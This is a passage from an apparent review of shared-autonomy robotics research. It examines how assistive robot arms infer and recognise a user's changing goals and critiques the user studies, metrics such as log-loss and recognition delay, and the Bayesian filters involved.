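A robot with a short memory can mistake a user's return to her own plan for adaptation. A pilot of the table-carrying task used a memory $k$ of one step. Sometimes the person and the robot gave way to each other at the same moment, and the person then returned to her first choice. Because the robot had just tried that direction, it inferred that she had adapted to it and went back to insisting. This oscillation occurred in 23 per cent of the samples, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. With a memory of three steps, the robot could recognise that she was resuming her own plan. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the memory, and a longer memory slows the robot's response when the user's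 behaviour really changes.

The two-bottle study nevertheless used $k=1$, because most participants who switched did so in response to the robot's last move. No value of $k$ would let the robot tell a persuaded user from a resigned one, since both give the same commands. The robot would need other evidence, such as the user's answer to a question or what she picks the next time she can choose freely.

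### Should the robot follow or steer?

For Javdani and colleagues' robot, the user's goal is right by definition, since the robot minimises the cost function of whichever goal she has. Nikolaidis and colleagues object that users sometimes choose badly, for example by picking up an object with an unstable grasp or stacking something heavy on something fragile. In his thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis argues more generally that robots with access to vast amounts of information should take the quality of people's decisions into account and actively guide them. A user holding a joystick can't see how uncertain the robot is about a bottle's position, and she may not know how much the arm can lift.

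Part of this case concerns targets rather than goals. For example, the robot might move the user from a slippery grasp to a firmer one on the same bottle. Javdani and colleagues' rule could also do this if the designer assigned a high cost to unstable grasps. The real disagreement is about whether the robot should steer the user to a different object.

The robot has reason to follow her because its ranking contains only what the designer put into it. If she wants the left bottle because it holds her medicine, a ranking by weight doesn't account for that. Following her also seems to increase trust. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), people trusted a robot significantly more when it adapted its recommendations to their preferences than when it didn't.

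The adaptation model cannot detect that its ranking is wrong. The values of 11 and 10 are fixed, and the user's commands change only the robot's beliefs about her goal and her adaptability. If she insists on the left-hand bottle because she can see that the right-hand one is leaking, the robot lowers its estimate of her adaptability. It eventually switches to the left-hand bottle, unless it is already close to the other one. Adaptable users who assume that the robot has a good reason are most at risk from a wrong ranking. If the participants' own choices had been the better ones, the nine who switched in the last trial would have got a worse result, and their trust in the robot would probably have been much the same.

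A designer could reduce this risk by making the value of each goal a third hidden variable. If the user kept refusing, the robot would then treat this partly as evidence that its ranking of the goals was wrong. It would still have to estimate how much of the refusal came from the user's stubbornness and how much from its own mistake, which requires some knowledge of how often users are right.

The robot can also give the user the information and let her decide. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models how a person's expectations of the robot's abilities change over time. At each point the robot either acts to reveal what it can do or takes the best action given what the person knows so far. For instance, it might let her watch it fail to lift a full bottle early on, so that she stops asking for that bottle later.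 In a study with people, this significantly improved team performance compared with policies based on the assumption that people adapt completely to the robot. It also lets the user act on her own reasons. If she knows that the arm can't lift the bottle, she may decide to pour out some of the water.

### Users who change their commands and keep their goals

Under the adaptation model, a push towards the right bottle is a sign that the user now wants it or wanted it all along. Aronson and Short (2024) show in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* that people also change how they steer because they have learned how the assistance works.

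In the first study, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into bubbles drifting across a screen. They played once without help, once with an equal blend of their commands and the program's, and once with the program in full control, when it used their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted. With the blend, many participants aimed at a group of bubbles and left the precise movements to the program. A belief over single bubbles describes these users poorly, because they didn't have a single bubble in mind. When the program had full control, some people pressed keys at random or hardly at all, but the program still treated each key press as evidence of a goal.

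The second study deliberately gave users the wrong assistance. Thirty passers-by tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets with a robot arm, while the program pulled the arm towards three empty points around the cups. At first, the user's and the program's commands had equal weight, and people succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts. The 16 people who had struggled most then used a slower arm, with 80 per cent of the weight on their own commands, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Five who had done well used a faster arm, with only 20 per cent of the weight on their commands, and still succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts.

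Aronson and Short take these successes as proof that users compensate for the assistance. Some of the successes may not show this, since a person who simply keeps correcting towards the cup will sometimes reach it. Better evidence is that participants improved with practice, averaging 0.3 more successes in the later attempts than in the earlier ones (p < 0.03), and that several described deliberate strategies. One participant first moved the arm around just to see how it responded. In the two-bottle task, an exploratory push like this could look like a change of goal and make the user seem adaptable.

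The cup study also shows that users can overcome a wrong ranking when their commands physically move the arm. Every participant got a cup at least once, although the cups weren't on the program's list of goals. In the two-bottle model, the user can't push back this way and has to rely on the robot noticing that she disagrees. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, propose analysing the assistance as a dynamical system that the user operates, which avoids assuming that she behaves as she would without help.

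### Influencing people only when it is safe

A robot that counts on the user to give way can also hurt her if she doesn't. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) studies this in a simulation where a person's arm and a robot's arm each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles. The robot can go for a bottle first so that the person takes a mug, but if she keeps reaching for the bottle, the arms may collide.

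Their method, SLIDE, uses a neural network to predict the person's movements for the next second, given what the robot plans to do. In training, the robot doesn't rely on the likeliest prediction. It plays against a simulated opponent who may choose the worst movement from the range that the network considers plausible. The robot's policy comes from a value function

$$V(z)=\max\Big\{c(z),\;\min\Big\{d(z),\;\min_{a}\max_{u\in\mathcal U}V(z')\Big\}\Big\}$$

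where $z$ combines the positions of the arms with the robot's belief about the person, $c$ is positive in a collision, and $d$ is zero or negative once the robot has reached an object. $\mathcal U$ is the range of plausible human movements, which depends on the robot's plan. If $V(z)$ is zero or less, the robot can get to an object without a collision whatever the person does within that range. So it may try to influence her as long as it has a safe alternative if she doesn't respond.

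In 1,000 simulated trials, SLIDE took 1.9 seconds on average to reach an object and collided with the person in 1.9 per cent of trials. A version whose predictions ignored the robot's plan took 2.5 seconds and collided in 1.5 per cent. Because collisions still occurred, the safety condition holds only approximately when neural networks learn it. When the simulated person never changed her goal, SLIDE did about as well, averaging 2.0 seconds with collisions in 1.8 per cent of trials, because it backed off and chose another object. When she always went for the object the robot seemed to be heading for, collisions rose to 3.8 per cent.

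The experiments used only a simulated person, who follows a rule that the researchers wrote. If the robot seems to be going for the same kind of object as she is, she switches to the one it seems least likely to go for. The network learned to predict people from data generated by this rule, so we can learn little from the results about how often a real person would give way. The robot also pursues an object of its own rather than assisting her. In one run, she gives up the blue bottle for the yellow mug after 1.2 seconds, and the run counts as a success because the robot got the bottle.

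## Tests with people: how well goal changes are recognised and predicted

To measure recognition delay, researchers need to know when the user changed her goal. In most tests with people, they either tell the user when to change it or have her press a button when she does.

### What a test has to measure

Tests should measure both recognition delay and false alarms, because an assistant can shorten its delay by treating every odd movement as a change of goal. They therefore also need trials in which the user makes slips and detours but keeps her goal. Ghose and colleagues measure the time of the assistant's last wrong guess, which helps to show when a correct first guess was lucky. To test prediction, researchers have to record the assistant's forecast before the user acts on her new goal and compare it with what she does next.

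Task time and user effort measure whether recognition helps the user, but her sense of control also matters. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that accurate inference makes assistance feel like an extension of the user's will, while poor inference leads to frustrating conflicts.

Many studies report the share of the trial during which the assistant had the right goal, but this measure can hide a complete failure to recognise a goal change. Suppose a trial lasts ten seconds and the user switches from the cup to the bottle after eight. One assistant predicts the cup throughout, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. Another takes two seconds to settle on the cup and half a second to switch to the bottle, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. The first assistant scores higher, although it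 works against the user for the last two seconds.

*Log-loss* is a better measure here because it penalises confident mistakes. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the assistant gives the user's true goal at each moment, and lower is better. If both assistants give their preferred goal a probability of 0.95, and the second gives even odds while it is undecided, the first has a log-loss of 0.64 and the second 0.33. An assistant that did no inference and always gave even odds would score 0.69, only slightly worse than the first.

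### Jain and Argall's filter

Jain and Argall, whose filter Ghose and colleagues adapted as a baseline, tested goal inference on a robot arm with people who changed goals during the task. Their belief update combines goal transitions with several cues:

$$b_t(g)\;\propto\;\Big[\prod_i P(\theta^i_t\mid g)\Big]\sum_{g'}P(g\mid g')\,b_{t-1}(g')$$

Each $\theta^i_t$ is one cue at time $t$. The filter multiplies the cues' probabilities, which assumes that the cues are independent once the goal is known. The switching probability is 10 per cent per update, divided equally among the other goals. The 2018 paper doesn't give the filter's update rate. If the filter updated 50 times per second, as Javdani and colleagues' arm does, a goal would last a fifth of a second on average.

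One version of the filter uses only the distance from the hand to each object, with nearer objects more likely to be the goal. The full version adds the user's commands. For each possible goal, the program works out which way an autonomous controller would move the hand and measures the angle $\varphi_g$ between that movement and the user's command. In effect, the command then has the probability

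$$P(u\mid s,g)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta\varphi_g}$$

where $\beta$ is the rationality parameter of the noisily rational user model. Jain and Argall set it to 0.045 after a pilot experiment. If the angle is in degrees, which the paper doesn't specify, a command at right angles to the controller's movement is 57 times less likely than one that matches it exactly. With half that $\beta$, which might suit someone with an unsteady hand, the ratio would be about 8 to 1.

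The two cues respond differently to a goal change. Suppose the cup and the bottle are both 40 cm from the starting point and 40 cm from each other. The user moves the hand halfway to the cup and then heads straight for the bottle. The distance cue favours the wrong goal for the next 11.5 cm, a third of the way to the bottle, because the hand is still closer to the cup. The command changes direction immediately, but the filter averages its observations over two seconds to suppress jitter, so after a clean switch the new commands take about a second to make up half of that average.

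The distance cue also allows the feedback loop that Javdani and colleagues tried to avoid, because the robot's own movements count as evidence of the user's goal.

The robot blends its own command with the user's according to its confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. It starts to help when the gap is more than 30 percentage points, and its share of the control never exceeds 70 per cent.

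### Twelve novices who changed goals on instruction

Twelve people who had never operated a robot arm controlled a Kinova MICO with a three-axis joystick. In three tasks they fetched objects, and in the fourth they poured and put things in a dish rack. For each task, they completed every goal, then did one extra trial in which they changed goal partway through and pressed a button to mark the change. Each person therefore made four instructed goal changes in each round of trials.

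The researchers compared both versions of their filter with Dragan and Srinivasa's amnesic and path-based predictors. The path-based method compares goals by how much closer the hand has come to each object since the start, because the path so far is the same for every goal and its cost cancels out. In the example above, this method also favours the cup for the first 11.5 cm of movement after the change.

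In the first round, people steered without help while all four methods inferred the goal. The path-based method was right for the largest share of the time when the goal stayed the same, and the full filter was right for the largest share when it changed, but neither lead was significant. In trials with a change, the full filter scored significantly better on log-loss than the path-based method (p < 0.01), which tended to give the abandoned goal a high probability.

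This comparison supports the filter as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the goal transitions, because the full filter also used the user's commands, which the path-based method ignored. The distance-only filter is a closer match to the path-based method because both rely on the hand's position, but it converts distance into probability with a different formula. Jain and Argall leave the effect of the switching probability to future work.

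Participants then repeated all the trials with assistance, first from the distance-only filter and then from the full one. With either filter, they finished faster and switched modes less often than without assistance (p < 0.001 for each), and they were faster with the full filter than with the distance-only one (p < 0.05). Practice may explain part of these gains, because everyone did the unassisted trials first and the full-filter trials last. The averages also combine trials with and without goal changes, so they don't show how much the assistance helped after a change.

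A recognition delay in seconds could have been calculated from the button press, but the paper doesn't report one. The closest measure is how far into the trial correct assistance first began. For every method except the path-based one, it began later in trials with a goal change.

### Sip-and-puff control and six users with impairments

*Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) reports a larger version of this study with 24 uninjured people and six people with motor impairments (four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy). Half of each group used the joystick, and the other half used a sip-and-puff tube, which controls one dimension at a time and so needs six control modes instead of three. The tasks and the instructed goal changes were the same. A journal article, *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition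 for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019), also describes the filter.

This time the program fitted $\beta$ to each person by choosing the value that gave the lowest log-loss on their movements in a training task. When Jain replaced people's own values with those of other participants, the inference got significantly worse (p < 0.001). Joystick users had higher values on average than sip-and-puff users, which means their commands pointed more reliably towards their goals.

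In trials with a goal change, the full filter had significantly lower log-loss than the path-based method for uninjured people with either interface (p < 0.01) and for impaired people with sip-and-puff (p < 0.05). For impaired people with a joystick, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The path-based method often could not recover from a change, particularly with more than two objects. Goal changes were still hard for every method, including the full filter, with significantly higher log-loss in trials with a change than in those without (p < 0.001).

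For the impaired users, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick than from the sip-and-puff tube. Jain had expected the opposite. Tremor or limited hand movement may have made these users' joystick commands noisier. Each interface had only three of these users, so the difference may reflect the individuals rather than the devices.

Assistance again reduced completion times and mode switches for both groups and both interfaces (p < 0.001). Participants rated how well the robot inferred their goal. The impaired sip-and-puff users gave the distance-only filter 5.5 out of 7 and the full filter 6.3. The thesis labels 1 as strong agreement, but its discussion treats high scores as favourable, so the labels are probably reversed.

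### How human observers recognise a change

Jain and Argall also tested how well people recognise a goal change. Twelve observers watched the arm replay 30 movements that an expert had recorded with a joystick. The scenes contained two to four objects, and in eight of the movements the expert switched goals partway. The observers named the object they thought the arm was heading for, or said "not sure", and could change their answer at any time.

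When the goal changed, observers were right less often but unsure no more often. Every moment was scored as right, unsure or wrong, so wrong answers must account for all the lost accuracy. The same was true of the four computer methods. Reducing a robot's help only when it is uncertain therefore gives little protection against a goal change, because the robot stays confident in the old goal for a while.

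The full filter was right more often than the observers, but the comparison counted the observers' reaction times against them, because they had to speak their answers, which an experimenter then entered with a button. The observers also partly made up for their lower accuracy by saying when they were unsure, which matters because it is usually better for an assistive robot to offer no help than to help with the wrong goal.

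Jain and Argall base their user model on 2009 work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum on how people infer goals from movement. In that work, participants watched animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several marked places and rated how likely each place was to be the figure's goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared these ratings with several models, including one in which the figure had a single fixed goal, one in which its goal could change along the way, and one in which it might pass through a subgoal.

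In the first two experiments, the changing-goal model matched people's ratings better than the fixed-goal model. Observers gave up an earlier interpretation more readily than someone who was sure the goal never changed would. In the third experiment, which used paths that suggested a stop on the way, the subgoal model fitted best. So observers don't treat every detour as a change of goal, and can still infer the same final goal if an intermediate stop explains the movement.

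These experiments can't provide a switching probability, because the researchers designed the figure's paths. The results show how observers interpret movement, not how often people change their goals while acting, and observers may expect more changes than people make. The results do support building goal transitions into a robot that should interpret movement as people do, which could make its behaviour easier for users to anticipate.

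### A sound that tells the user to switch

In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied goal changes in the middle of a reach. Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used a robot arm to pick up one of three stationery items. In the first scenario they kept one goal. In the second, a sound signalled them to switch to another item when the hand crossed an invisible line. In the third they went back and forth, for example from item A towards B and then back to A. Each person did 36 trials, half with a game controller and half with a haptic device, a handle that can push back on the hand.

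The researchers compared unassisted control, standard blending and a new method that lets the user feel what the robot has inferred. It blends commands as standard blending does, but also changes how the arm resists movement. When the robot's confidence is low, the arm moves most easily in the direction the robot favours and resists most in the opposite direction. When its confidence is high, the arm pulls in the favoured direction. A user who has switched to item B and feels the arm resisting can tell that the robot's inferred goal is still A.

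Chen and colleagues measured disagreement as one minus the average cosine of the angle between the user's command and the robot's. It is 0 when the commands point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Standard blending shortened the task compared with unassisted control but didn't noticeably reduce disagreement. In the back-and-forth scenario, disagreement was higher with blending than without assistance. The new method significantly reduced time and disagreement, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it.

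Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of standard blending to poor communication. Their belief update is another likely cause. It has no goal transitions, so the user's new commands have to cancel all the evidence for the first item. Testing a version with a switching probability would have shown how much of the disagreement came from slow recognition.

Lower disagreement also doesn't prove that the robot recognised the new goal sooner. Disagreement falls if the robot's command turns towards the user's, but it falls just as much if the user gives in to the robot's resistance and steers towards the robot's command. The sound marks when the instruction was given, so the researchers could have measured the recognition delay separately, but they don't report it.

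Average accuracy can also mislead in the back-and-forth trials. If the user starts towards goal A, switches to B and returns to A, an assistant that detects neither change still has the right goal at the beginning and the end.

### Gaze as evidence of a new goal

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so gaze could reveal a new goal before the joystick does. Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021), in *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, recorded the eye movements of people moving objects by teleoperation in a simulated scene. They used hidden Markov models, which use a series of observations to infer a hidden state that can change over time. The models predicted the user's current intention well and also worked for new users and new object arrangements.

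In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) combined gaze with joystick control of a real robot arm. Twenty people watched a bin of items on a screen and picked out three in a set order. An eye tracker on the monitor recorded where they looked. The program kept only fixations, in which the eyes rest on one place for at least 100 milliseconds.

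The robot takes more control as the entropy of its belief falls. On average, it reached 90 per cent confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds, and people picked each item in 4.4 seconds. With two comparison methods that didn't use gaze, they took 11.2 and 24.7 seconds. The paper doesn't report how often the robot's confident guess was right. It also doesn't test the same system without gaze, so the speed may come from the earlier assistance or the joystick-based inference rather than from eye tracking.

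Participants changed goals only after completing a pick, and none had to abandon an item in the middle of a reach. Genua and colleagues nevertheless describe the system as responsive to changes in intent. Their belief update gives reason for doubt. With their settings, it amounts to

$$b_t(g)\;\propto\;b_{t-1}(g)\,\big[0.2+0.8\,P(M_t\mid g)\,P(Z_t\mid g)\big]$$

where $M_t$ is the motion command and $Z_t$ is the gaze. The 0.2 keeps a single observation from having too much influence, but without goal transitions the new evidence still has to cancel all of the old.

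The study also shows why participants' ratings are a poor measure of how well a system recognises goals. One comparison method was told the target in advance and inferred nothing. Participants still gave it 6.10 out of 7 for understanding their intentions, not significantly different from the 6.35 they gave the system that did infer them. Ratings of control were also similar, at 5.80 and 5.65 respectively.

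Gaze could help a filter with a switching probability detect a goal change sooner. In the earlier cup-and-bottle example, with a 5 per cent switching probability and odds of 38 to 1 for the cup, it takes three pushes towards the bottle before the bottle leads. Suppose each step the user spends looking at the bottle counts as much as a push, and she looks at it for two steps before she touches the stick. The odds for the cup fall to about 1.2 to 1, and her first push puts the bottle ahead. But if she was only checking that the arm wouldn't knock the bottle over, those two steps still reduce the belief in the cup from 0.97 to about 0.55, and the robot stops most of its help even though she still wants the cup. A test of gaze therefore needs trials in which people look at objects they don't want.

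### Vision-language models and the next subtask

Systems built on large pretrained models can infer goals such as "open the oven" that a filter over object positions can't represent. Fu and colleagues discuss CASPER, which uses a vision-language model (trained on both images and text) to infer the user's intention from her teleoperation history. Once CASPER has confirmed the intention, the robot performs the whole skill by itself. A user who changes her mind while it does so can't redirect it just by steering, because the robot no longer shares control with her.

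Fu and colleagues keep the user in control throughout. Their robot blends its help with the user's commands, and returns full control to her if those commands fit none of the goals the language model has proposed. This is a sensible response to an unanticipated goal change, because the robot stops pulling towards the old goal even if it can't identify the new one.

Twelve people tested the system on various tabletop tasks. They spent less time teleoperating and were more satisfied than with other shared-autonomy methods. Both results depend on the whole system, including how well it carries out the skills. A direct test of its predictions would measure how often the user's next goal was already on the list before she gave her first command towards it, and how highly the system ranked that goal.

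### Changes that nobody asked for

An instructed change is easier to study than a spontaneous one, but it may be easier to recognise. Someone who hears a sound and has been told what to do next turns towards the new object immediately. Someone who is changing her mind may first slow down, look around or stop steering, which could make an assistant's predictions better or worse. Chen and colleagues' back-and-forth trials imitate the path of an indecisive user, but the participants had nothing to decide because they knew what they were supposed to do.

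CAPIR's players were free to switch ghosts, but the researchers didn't record when they did. Fern and colleagues assigned goals to prevent such changes. A study of spontaneous changes could let people choose their goals freely, and afterwards show them a recording and ask when they changed their minds. Their answers would be less exact than if they pressed a button at each change, but asking afterwards wouldn't interrupt the task.

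There is even less evidence that robots can predict goal changes. The closest is Nikolaidis and colleagues' hallway study, which found a tendency across a group but didn't forecast when a particular user would change her goal. In the table, "no" means the test didn't compare a forecast of a goal change with what the user did next, even if the model allowed for changes.

| Study | Users | Cause of goal change | Main measures | Advance prediction tested? |
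|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fern and colleagues, games | 12 people | None; assigned goals | Actions saved | No |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Simulated | Next subtask | Usefulness of help | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, CAPIR | 20 people | Finished subtask or free choice | Rated usefulness, time | No |
| Javdani and colleagues, grasping and feeding | 10 and 22 people | None during a trial | Time, input, preference | No |
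| Pellegrinelli and colleagues, gift-wrapping | 26 people | Finished box | Time, near-collisions, idle time | No |
| Sarratt and Jhala | Simulated | Scripted or random switch | Recognition delay, accuracy, steps | No |
| Macindoe | Simulated | Random switch or game event; none in Cops and Robbers | Steps | No |
| Puig and colleagues | Simulated; 10 people | None described | Task speed | No |
| Gopinath and Argall | Simulated; 8 people | Repeated switches in simulation; planned next step with people | Accuracy; button presses, time | No |
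| Ghose and colleagues, kitchen | Simulated; one researcher | Switch to another recipe | Recognition delay, last wrong guess, extra steps, accuracy | No |
| Murata | One person with a robot | Changed arrangement | Task success | No |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 people | Next connector, failed push or withdrawn request | Time, effort, failures, ratings | No |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, bottles | 51 people | Robot's movement | Bottle reached, trust | No |
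| Nikolaidis and colleagues, table and hallway | 69 and 58 people | Robot's behaviour | Share who adapted | Only as a group tendency |
| Aronson and Short | 24 and 30 people | None instructed | Success, strategies | No |
| Pandya and colleagues | Simulated | Robot's movement | Time, collisions | Only with a simulated person |
| Jain and Argall, teleoperation | 12 people | Instruction | Accuracy, log-loss, time, mode switches | No |
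| Jain, two interfaces | 30 people | Instruction | Accuracy, log-loss, time, mode switches, ratings | No |
| Jain and Argall, observers | 12 people watching | Recorded switch | Right, wrong and unsure answers | No |
| Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum | People watching animations | Paths designed by researchers | Fit between models and judgments | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 12 people | Sound during the reach | Time, disagreement, ratings | No |
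| Genua and colleagues | 20 people | Next item in a set order | Time, input, confidence, ratings | No |
| Fu and colleagues | 12 people | Next subtask | Teleoperation time, satisfaction | Proposes next goals; no forecast score cited |
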